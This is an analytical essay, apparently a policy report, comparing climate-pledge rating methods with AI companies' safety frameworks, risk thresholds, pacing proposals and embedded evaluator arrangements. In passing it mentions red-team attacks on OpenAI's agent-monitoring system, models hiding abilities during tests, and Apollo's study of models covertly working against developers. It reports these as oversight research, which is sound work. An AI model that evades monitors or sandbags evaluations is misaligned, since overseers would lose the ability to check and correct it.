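Anthropic says it could have defined the highest safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Instead, it now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also promises to publish a risk report every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals on which it will grade its own progress. It describes these goals as public targets rather than hard commitments. The announcement is fairly frank, although it never uses the word "pause".

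Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who put the commercial argument more bluntly, saying that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Barrett and Dannenberg's players behaved similarly. Groups that contributed 50 chips or fewer had far more free riders in the first stage than the successful groups, and seeing others hold back led the more cooperative players to give less in the second stage. The parallel makes Anthropic's decision to ease its restrictions understandable, but also shows why a pledge that lasts only while others cooperate offers little protection.

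Many people had believed the promise was firmer. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider gives a personal defence of the change. One reader replied on the forum LessWrong that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments.

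Whether Anthropic complied depends on what one takes the commitment to be. If it committed to a framework that it may revise, revising the framework openly doesn't break the commitment, so Anthropic can claim to have complied. But the revision greatly reduced the depth of the pledge. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, so it removed the hardest requirements before they could take effect. This is close to what Downs and colleagues would predict for a demanding promise with no penalty for breaking it.

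The earlier policy did have some effect, however. Anthropic says that it developed better filters for dangerous biological and chemical requests to comply with the policy, and it activated the stronger safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. It also notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of its own. This is the company's own account, but the safeguards are at least a concrete change in conduct. Anthropic acknowledges that they were practical for one company to adopt alone.

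The AI Safety Index panel said the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", but the grades barely reflect this criticism. Of the four companies, only OpenAI got a lower overall letter grade than in the previous edition, while Meta's rose. Frameworks are one of six graded areas, so cutting Anthropic's framework grade by a full letter, from B- to C-, would have lowered its overall score by only 0.17 points and left its overall grade at C+.

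### Does the AI Safety Index influence companies?

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that its survey is "already having an impact in internal discussions". As evidence, he said that more than half of the companies had answered the latest survey, after little or no interest at first, and that this "shows that they care".

It probably shows that some companies care about their grades. But answering a survey takes little effort and can slightly raise a company's score. Tegmark also has an interest in the index appearing influential, and he did not name any decision that a company had changed because of it. Companies may well discuss the index internally and then decide only to improve how they present themselves.

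Meta's progress is a more promising sign. The company rose from sixth place to fourth, and the Future of Life Institute notes that Meta's framework now describes in more detail how it identifies risks. But Meta may have been responding to lawmakers. The institute observes that several companies, including Meta, updated their frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and the European Union approached.

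The summer 2026 edition of the index added indicators on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. If companies now improve faster on these than on comparable practices that the index doesn't grade, and no new law explains the difference, that would be much stronger evidence of the index's influence than the institute's survey response rate.

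## What could serve as AI's equivalent of a temperature goal?

The AI Safety Index can rank Anthropic above Meta, but its grades don't show how much safety would be enough. Climate raters can judge whether a pledge is enough because governments agreed on a temperature limit and scientists turned it into a carbon budget. Researchers and AI companies have proposed several numbers that might serve the same purpose for AI.

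### Five conditions

The temperature goal is useful to raters because it meets five conditions:

1. Everyone counts in one unit, the tonne of carbon dioxide, and can convert other gases into it.
2. Contributions add up, since a tonne from Norway warms the planet as much as a tonne from India.
3. Scientists have measured the starting point, meaning past emissions and the warming so far.
4. A tested model connects contributions to the outcome.
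5. Governments have agreed on a limit.

Science alone could not meet the fifth condition. Climate scientists can estimate how much damage each extra tenth of a degree will do, but not how much damage people should accept. Governments settled that in negotiations, where small island states pushed for 1.5 °C because they could lose much of their land in a warmer world. The IPCC published its full report on 1.5 °C in 2018, three years after the Paris Agreement. An AI benchmark would also be partly a political choice, so it is possible without a scientifically correct number, though the other four conditions are harder to meet.

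### Does AI meet them?

METR's time horizon is the best-known unit of AI progress. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs for it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It also concluded that capabilities are getting harder to measure.

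One reason is that the tests become too easy for strong models. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, describes an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's suite had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and METR often had to guess how long people would take on those. If a treaty had set a limit of 24 hours, nobody could have said whether this model exceeded it.

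METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks, but these are harder to mark. A computer can check whether a program runs, but a person has to judge whether a research idea is any good, and judges may disagree. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its own researchers scored the results and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

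The time horizon is also an uneven unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Another reanalysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), found that the doubling time barely changes under different assumptions, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A shift that large equals a little over four months of progress at the current doubling time.

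Test results may also be a poor guide to how models perform in ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data from inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80 percent success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as those in the companies' data. Even a perfect measure of capability would not measure danger, which also depends on a model's safeguards and on who can use it.

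The second condition fails more completely. Suppose five companies release equally capable models that together create a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe. If any one company withdrew its model, criminals could use the other four, and the chance would fall only to 0.99 percent. Each company can truthfully say that it adds 0.01 percentage points, but the five contributions sum to 0.05 percentage points, a twentieth of the actual risk. This matters in practice because Stelling and colleagues found "marginal risk" clauses in the 2025 frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic's clause allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer had already created the same danger without equivalent protection.

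Outsiders can rarely see the evidence needed to measure a baseline. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the assessors had unusually good access and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarises the central estimate as capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

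No tested model connects what a company does with the chance of a catastrophe. The closest substitutes forecast when dangerous capabilities will arrive. There is no agreed limit either, since the Seoul commitments left each company to choose its own.

### A numerical risk tolerance

A risk tolerance is the greatest probability and severity of harm that a developer says it will accept. It would be the most direct equivalent of a temperature goal, because it specifies the outcome people want to avoid. Stelling and her co-authors at SaferAI want every company to publish one. They argue that a company without a stated tolerance still accepts some risk through its choice of safeguards, but outsiders cannot see how much. A published figure would also make it obvious when a company relaxed its standards.

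So far companies have done very little to define a risk tolerance. SaferAI gave Meta the highest score for this, 22 percent. OpenAI got 16 percent and xAI 13, and almost all the others got less than 10.

Some frameworks put a number on severity. xAI's refers to more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or cyberterrorism. OpenAI's counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. But neither company says what probability of such harm it would accept, and without that the figures do not limit anything. A one-in-ten chance of killing 1,000 people would fit the same definition as a one-in-a-million chance.

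To state the probability of a catastrophe, a company would have to break each route to it into steps and estimate the probability of each step. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance each year that a terrorist group tries to make a biological weapon with a company's model, a 5 percent chance that it gets past the safeguards, and a 2 percent chance that it then succeeds because of the model's help. Multiplying these gives 0.01 percent a year. If each estimate could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the true figure could be from about 0.0004 to 0.27 percent. No company publishes probabilities for its scenarios, and only Meta and xAI describe the scenarios in any detail.

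### A risk budget for five developers

Suppose that society accepts a 1 percent chance of an AI catastrophe over ten years, and that each of five developers has the same independent chance, *p*, of causing one in that time. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)⁵, which equals 99 percent when *p* is about 0.2 percent.

Each developer could then impose a risk of about 0.02 percent a year, or 1 in 5,000. A developer that released four models a year could allow each a risk of about 1 in 20,000. This resembles dividing a carbon budget among countries, but the calculation is correct only if the risks are independent. The table shows what could happen if all five developers reported 0.2 percent.

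| How the risks are related | Chance of a catastrophe in ten years |
|---|---|
| Fully independent | 1.0% |
| Half of each risk comes from one flaw that all five share | 0.6% |
| All of each risk comes from one shared flaw | 0.2% |
| All five rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, in which case each developer's risk is 10% | 3.0% |

A shared flaw makes the sum too high, because all five companies would be counting the same event. That event might be worse than a failure at one company, since there would be no unaffected models to fall back on. The sum can also be too low if the companies share a mistaken assumption. In the last row, each company has reported its risk honestly on the assumption that, say, a standard training method works as intended. Developers use similar methods and read the same research, so if one is wrong about this, the others probably are too.

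Experience would not reveal the mistake in time. A developer whose true risk was 2 percent, ten times its share, would have a 98 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe for the decade. Even if all five developers were that dangerous, there would be a 90 percent chance that none of them caused one. Climate scientists, by contrast, can compare their projections with new measurements every year.

The budget also brings back the argument about fair shares. If a sixth developer enters the market, either the first five have to accept smaller shares or the total rises. Large developers might want shares in proportion to their number of users, while small ones would prefer equal shares.

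### Capability thresholds

Most companies already use capability thresholds, so these would be the easiest benchmark to adopt. A shared version would require every company to either add the same safeguards or stop once a model could do a particular dangerous thing.

At present, companies' thresholds are usually too vague to serve as an equivalent of a temperature goal. Eight of the 12 companies that SaferAI examined scored 10 percent or less for quantitative thresholds, often because they used phrases such as "meaningful uplift". One of OpenAI's thresholds is among the few that include a number. It is met if AI allows the company to make a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to sustain that pace for several months.

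Even a numerical threshold is hard to apply. Google DeepMind's earlier framework gave a doubling of the pace of progress as an example of substantial acceleration. METR's interval for Anthropic, 1.3 to 3 times, includes a doubling, so even assessors with privileged access to a company could not say confidently whether it had crossed such a threshold. They could say that it had not crossed a fivefold threshold, although each company measures from a different starting period.

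Tests for dangerous knowledge have a similar problem. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the researcher Luca Righetti's argument that a model that fails a test of biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may still be unable to help a beginner make a weapon. Righetti suggests designing tests whose results would persuade almost anyone, such as a randomised trial of whether beginners with access to a model get further than beginners without it. Such trials may be too slow, as Anthropic found with its own.

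A threshold also needs a matching standard for safeguards. A company could promise, for example, that fewer than 1 percent of attempts to get around its model's restrictions would succeed. SaferAI found no company that specified such a standard.

*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) raises a more basic objection to waiting until danger is close. Westover, who writes for the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI progress, compares waiting to driving towards a cliff and planning to brake near the edge, when the brakes may be weaker than the driver expects. Thieves could also steal a company's methods before any of its models reached the threshold.

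### Training compute and perplexity

Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, is AI's closest equivalent to the tonne of carbon dioxide. It is measured in a single unit, and anyone with the records can add it up. Governments could track it because it depends on chips that only a few companies make. Models trained with more compute also tend to be more capable.

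Scholefield and her co-authors reviewed proposals for international agreements and found a 10,000-fold range of thresholds, from 10²¹ operations, suggested by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, to 10²⁵, suggested by the campaign group PauseAI. The EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with "systemic risk", while President Biden's 2023 executive order, since revoked, required companies to report models above 10²⁶. A draft treaty by Tolga Bilge comes closest to a hard ceiling. It would reserve models above 10²³ operations for a joint international laboratory and ban any model above 2.5 × 10²⁵.

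A fixed compute limit becomes more lenient over time because developers learn to do more with the same compute. If the compute needed for a given level of ability halved every eight months, then after two years a limit of 10²⁵ operations would allow models as capable as those that originally needed 8 × 10²⁵. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler suggest revising compute thresholds as often as every couple of months. The limit may also miss improvements made after the main training run, depending on which operations it counts. Compute is therefore more useful for choosing which models to inspect than for deciding which are safe.

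*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) instead proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research on making its models more capable. Companies would publish how they use their compute, and independent auditors would check these reports. In the paper's example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for this research. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that capping the share at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

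A cap on the share of compute used for capabilities research allows more research as a company grows. Under a 15 percent cap, a company with 100 units of compute would have to cut capabilities research from 64 units to 15. If it then quadrupled its chips, its limit would rise to 60 units, close to the original 64. Westover suggests avoiding this by limiting the compute to 10 percent of what the company was using at the end of 2026.

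Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed shared limits based on perplexity and other measurements. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A model that gives each correct next word a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Developers would agree not to go below a certain perplexity until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. The limit would tighten automatically as training methods improved, because it applies to the result of training rather than the amount of compute.

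Pachocki himself lists four problems, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine:

- Perplexity is hard to compare between companies.
- It does not correspond to any particular dangerous ability.
- It misses improvements made after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training.
- Nobody knows how low it can go.

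Larsen and colleagues are more worried about cheating. A company could train a model never to produce the letter Z. The model would then assign zero probability to any Z in real text, so its perplexity would be infinite even though it could still be extremely capable. An auditor would notice this trick but might miss a subtler one. Companies could also keep discovering better methods without using them, then advance very quickly once the limit ended. Larsen and colleagues still think the proposal would help, though less than some alternatives.

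### Standards from other hazardous industries

Other industries have put numbers on acceptable risk. In the United States, nuclear regulators use a guideline of no more than one case of severe core damage per 10,000 years of reactor operation. Aviation regulators expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than once per billion flight hours. SaferAI, whose criteria draw partly on these industries, argues that the public may expect similar assurance from AI companies.

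Engineers can estimate these rates because they have tested pumps, valves and engines for decades, and because reactors and aircraft of one design behave in much the same way. AI developers have no comparable record. Their products change every few months and behave differently depending on who uses them and how. A model may also hide its abilities during a test. Aviation became safer largely because investigators learned from crashes, but the worst AI accidents might be impossible to recover from.

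The definition of failure would also be hard to transfer. Core damage is a specific event that often harms nobody, because a containment building surrounds the reactor. AI has no agreed early-stage event that a regulator could count.

The burden of proof is easier to apply to AI than the numbers are. Miotti and Wasil want developers to provide "affirmative evidence of safety", so that a regulator would not first have to prove a model dangerous. But Westover doubts that anyone yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and he fears that auditors under commercial pressure would approve weak arguments.

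### Delay to dangerous capabilities

The last candidate measures a pledge by how long it delays the development of more capable AI. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, defines pacing as controlling when developers build AI above a specified level of capability. Time is a unit everyone understands, and researchers could use the delay to improve safeguards.

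There is no agreement on how much time is enough. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies have to slow the improvement of their models so that risk prevention can keep up. He believes even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. The AI Futures Project has called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

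Delays at different companies cannot simply be added together. Suppose the leading company would build a dangerous model in 12 months and its closest rival would do so in 14. A six-month wait by the leader alone would delay the first dangerous model by only two months, and the same wait by the rival alone would not delay it. The total delay depends on whether the fastest developers wait together, which is why the AI Futures Project thinks a long slowdown would probably require an agreement with China.

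### What did Anthropic's six weeks achieve?

The AI Futures Project has used this measure on a real decision. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had delayed training its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage saying that pretraining would start at least six weeks late, in January instead of November. Anthropic wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

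Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that dangerous capabilities were postponed by a median of only two to three days, less than 1 percent of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

The estimate is so low mainly because it assumes Anthropic's research continues during the delay. Its researchers can still run experiments and look for better training methods with the models they already have, and the postponed model will benefit from what they find. They lose only the extra help the new model would have given them. As a rough illustration, if that model would have made research 6 percent faster for 42 days, researchers would lose about two and a half days of progress without it. The project's own calculation is more complicated.

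The result also depends on a forecast of how AI will speed up research. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the project's model, which estimates how much effective compute, a measure that combines hardware with better methods, a company would need to build an "automated coder". This is an AI so useful that the company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model set this amount using METR's time horizons. Lifland and colleagues called that a huge weakness, because no one knows which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any does.

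The forecasters now prefer to use coding uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up a company's engineers. They assume that the gain over normal speed keeps doubling at a steady rate. If AI makes engineers 1.5 times as fast today, the gain is 0.5. After one doubling, the engineers are twice as fast, and after three they are five times as fast. The forecast is therefore sensitive to both today's uplift and the doubling time, and companies do not routinely publish either.

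Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect of the six weeks. The estimate of two or three days also leaves out the main purpose of the delay. If Anthropic used the time to prevent the theft of its next model, that could matter far more than those few days. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post added that Anthropic was moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety work, which a calculation of the training date alone would not capture.

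The same kind of modelling gives much larger effects for rules that apply to every new model. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly better model for its own AI research, and Anthropic is testing a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, separately tested this rule in the AI Futures Project's model.

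| Measure | Source | What it postpones | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait for every new model | Lifland | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
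| 60-day wait for every new model | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15% cap on compute for capabilities research | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

These estimates are very uncertain, and nearly all of them come from one group's model. The differences between the rows are more believable than the exact figures. A repeated 14-day wait has more effect than a single six-week delay because it slows the research that produces each later model. Knowing this helps a rater, who might rank the two the other way from the headline numbers.

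But the calculation is much weaker than a climate projection. Climate scientists can test their models against more than a century of temperatures, while nobody has observed an intelligence explosion or the effect of postponing one. The calculation also produces only a date, and an analyst would need a second model, which does not exist, to estimate how much safer the delay makes the world.

### Should anyone choose a rough number now?

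Westover argues that developers and governments should not wait for a mature science of risk assessment. He thinks recent security failures already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe, so even a crude limit would be an improvement. Among other measures, he suggests that companies wait six months before using new models for AI research. An auditor could check whether a company had waited far more easily than a claim that a model has a 0.2 percent chance of causing a catastrophe.

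The history of the temperature goal gives this argument some support. Governments adopted 2 °C while scientists were still unsure how strongly the climate would respond, and later added a stricter aim. With a shared number, analysts had a benchmark and could see what to study next. Larsen and colleagues hope for something similar from a perplexity limit, which developers could amend as they discovered its flaws.

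A bad number is hard to get rid of. Companies would design their work around it, as the perplexity example shows, and could claim to be safe because they were under the limit. People could also take a figure such as 1 percent to be more scientific than it is. Companies might then treat it as permission to impose a 1 percent chance of catastrophe on people who had never agreed to it.

A limit can also be too strict. Westover acknowledges that a long pause could delay the benefits of AI or allow a hostile country to build powerful AI first. If companies keep improving their methods while a limit is in force, progress may also jump when it ends. Larsen and colleagues reply that the time gained could still outweigh the later jump, and that governments could lift the limit gradually.

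AI also changes much faster than the climate. A temperature limit chosen in 2015 still makes sense today, but time horizons grow about tenfold in a year if they double every 3.6 months. Any limit on capability or compute would need frequent review, and every review would give companies a chance to lobby for a looser limit.

A rough number is therefore easiest to justify when it limits something a company does, such as how long it waits or how much compute it uses for capabilities research. An auditor can check these, and a mistake in the number would be fairly easy to correct. An official probability of catastrophe is much harder to justify, because nobody could tell whether a company was within it. Companies should still publish the risk tolerance they use, since outsiders can criticise a number like OpenAI's "thousands of people" only because OpenAI published it.

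## Which climate rating techniques transfer to AI commitments?

Only a few climate rating techniques depend on an agreed limit, so AI raters can use most of the others now. In the table, "with changes" means a rater would have to replace some part of the technique that relies on emissions data.

| Technique | What it needs | Does AI supply it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrity checklist | Public promises with features outsiders can check | Yes | Transfers as it is |
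| Public record of revisions | Every old version of a promise | Yes, if someone saves them | Transfers as it is |
| Separate ratings for promises and practice | Evidence of conduct | Partly | Transfers with changes |
| Poorer grade for borderline cases | Ordered categories and a modest margin of error | Categories, but with wide margins | Transfers with changes |
| Interim deadlines | Steps towards a dated goal | Steps, but no date | Transfers with changes |
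| "If everyone did the same" | A way to work out the combined effect | Only in words | Transfers with changes |
| Validation by an outside body | A published standard and access to evidence | Some access, no standard | Transfers with changes |
| Expiry and renewal | An interval that suits the pace of change | Yes, but a much shorter one | Transfers with changes |
| Fair shares | A total to divide | No | Does not transfer |
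| Aggregate gap | A benchmark, and contributions that add up | No | Does not transfer |

### Integrity checklists

METR and SaferAI already use checklists for safety frameworks. Most of the Net Zero Tracker's criteria have close equivalents in AI, and some would catch loopholes that a general question about "scope" or "transparency" might miss.

| Climate criterion | Equivalent question about an AI pledge |
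|---|---|
| Formal status | Is it in an adopted policy, or did an executive only say it? |
| Published plan | Does the company say which tests and safeguards it will use, and who decides? |
| Annual reporting | Does it report results on a fixed schedule? |
| Carbon credits | When may it lower its safeguards because a rival's model is just as dangerous? |
| Gases | Which risks does it cover? |
| Value chain | Does it cover models that only the company's own staff use? |

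The checklist question about formal status matters in practice. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on X that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. OpenAI announced its programme two months later and presented it as fulfilling the White House accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, points out that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. A checklist would have shown from the start that this pledge existed only as a post by one executive.

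A single pass mark would work even worse for AI commitments than for net zero pledges, because only 12 frameworks have been published and one company's revision would move the pass rate by eight percentage points. A rater should therefore report each item separately.

### A public record of revisions

Anyone can record revisions by saving each version of a pledge and comparing it with the one before. This method needs no benchmark and would have exposed the change in Brazil's baseline immediately.

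Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy shows why the record should go back several versions. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* reproduces the company's 2024 announcement of a more flexible policy, which kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. In February 2026, version 3.0 dropped the unilateral commitment to pause. Signal and Syntax (2026) reports that a further update on 29 April gave the company's independent governance body a bigger role in external reviews. Someone who compared only the last two versions would see a modest improvement and miss the much larger retreat in February.

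The record should therefore show whether each change strengthens or weakens the promise, and what reason the company gave. It should also include promises that executives make in interviews and posts, because a company can quietly stop repeating these without publishing a revised document.

### Separate ratings for promises and practice

The Climate Action Tracker can rate policies separately from targets because it has emissions data that don't depend on what a government promised. Evidence about AI companies' conduct is patchier, but some exists. METR reports that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents for misbehaviour. They found several new vulnerabilities that reading OpenAI's framework could not have revealed.

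AI raters need to add a third possible result to the technique. Practice can match a promise, fall short of it, or be invisible to outsiders. Suppose a company makes ten promises, and a rater finds that it kept four, broke one and left no evidence about five. A score of 40 percent would count the five unknowns as failures, while 80 percent would ignore them. Reporting "four kept, one broken, five unknown" is more honest and shows the company what to disclose.

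Assessors also shouldn't average the two ratings. Altman's pledge of employee-like access would score highly as a promise. But Transluce, one of the groups OpenAI gave access to, wrote that its access was not comparable to an employee's. An average would give OpenAI a middling grade and hide the difference between what Altman offered and what the company delivered.

### Borderline cases

When a country's result is between two categories, the Climate Action Tracker gives it the worse one. Raters of AI commitments can apply the same rule to vague wording. If a company says it "may" notify the authorities, raters should treat it as though it had not promised to.

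AI is harder to measure. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had read both versions, calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

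A rater who gave borderline cases the poorer grade would have treated the threshold as crossed. That seems right for an early warning, since missing a real crossing may be much worse than doing some extra testing after a false alarm.

But the rule becomes absurd if a rater always assumes the worst plausible value. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's estimate of how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how its staff analysed the benchmark scores. A rater who assumed 2.9 would conclude that the company had crossed every lower threshold. The rater should instead decide beforehand how likely a crossing must be to count, for example one in four. Anthropic's August estimate would probably still count as a crossing, but a threshold of 2.8 would not count as crossed.

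Companies might respond to such a rule by measuring less. A rater can discourage this by giving a missing measurement the same grade as a borderline one.

### Interim deadlines

A company that promises net zero by 2050 can set a target for 2030 because it knows both the end point and the date. AI developers don't know when their models will become dangerous, so they cannot set interim targets in the same way, but they can still set dates for actions. The Midas Project could count the companies that had kept their Seoul promise because the text required a framework by a particular summit. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support evaluators who work inside AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

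A deadline is not enough if a model reaches dangerous capabilities before it. Suppose a company promises in January to protect its model weights much better by December, but its new model crosses the relevant capability threshold in August. The company could keep its promise and still leave a dangerous model poorly protected for four months. It should instead promise the stronger protection by December or before any model crosses the threshold, whichever comes first.

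### If everyone did the same

The Climate Action Tracker's categories correspond to the warming that would follow if every country made a comparable effort. Nobody can calculate an equivalent figure for AI, but a rater can still work out what would happen if every developer adopted a particular clause.

This technique is most useful for conditional promises. Suppose four developers have safeguards that stop 99 percent of attempts to misuse their models, and a fifth has safeguards that stop only 90 percent. If their promises allow them to match the weakest safeguards on the market, the first four can drop to 90 percent. When a sixth developer arrives with safeguards that stop 70 percent, the other five can drop to 70 percent too. Each decision looks reasonable alone, but the least careful company sets the standard for all of them.

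Suppose each company promises to pause if its main rivals do. If they all wait for someone else to move first, nobody pauses. A joint pause becomes possible if each company also promises to announce when it is ready to pause and to let outsiders confirm that it has stopped. The test therefore distinguishes between two conditional promises that might score the same on a checklist.

The test gives only rough results. Analysts may disagree about how rivals would react, and the test cannot show whether one harmful clause is twice as bad as another. It also gives all developers equal weight, although a pause by the leader matters more than one by a company two years behind. A rater should publish the reasoning in words, not as a score.

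### Validation by an outside body

AI has no published standard like the one SBTi's validators apply. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that no such standard exists for evaluators who work inside companies. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies rarely make standardised claims that someone could clearly confirm or refute, and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control.

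Developers have nevertheless started to give outside evaluators internal access. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR staff employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Anthropic wants outsiders to examine this material and publish their conclusions.

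A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with the terms of the two OpenAI agreements whose publication limits are clearest. The Transluce terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
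|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Subject | Risk assessments of Anthropic's models | Whether models could covertly work against their developers | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Access | Similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, selected tests and records of past runs |
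| What the company may redact | Material in predefined categories, which Anthropic interprets | Confidential information, but not findings merely because they are unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Other limits on publication | Anthropic says it has no veto | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

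Transluce has some protection against these limits. It will publish which access requests OpenAI approved or declined, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the unredacted report. But readers will learn nothing directly about OpenAI's internal-only models, which may be its most capable.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far (training in which a model learns from rewards), and can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's work is less like validation because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz compares Goodfire's work to contract work.

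Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to OpenAI's employees, and none can read the company's internal Slack messages. She considers interviews important because staff can point out what evaluators have missed. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to people it has not already approved, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

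*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. When evaluators do publish, they should still state what they first found and how long the flaw had existed, or readers will see only the repaired system.

### Can evaluators be independent of their hosts?

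Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few people and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives them. Anthropic compares the arrangement to resident bank examiners, but a bank has no power to dismiss its examiners.

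METR's published work is some evidence against the charge. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a survey with a small sample and overly coarse questions. METR then got deeper access, and in November it publicly disagreed with Anthropic again, this time about the early warning threshold. It took no payment for the autumn assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of AI models. SBTi Services, by contrast, charges the companies whose targets it checks.

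Evaluators who kept their access after past disagreements could still lose it next year, and they could become more cautious to avoid that. A common fund and a legal right of access would guard against this better than the evaluators' good character.

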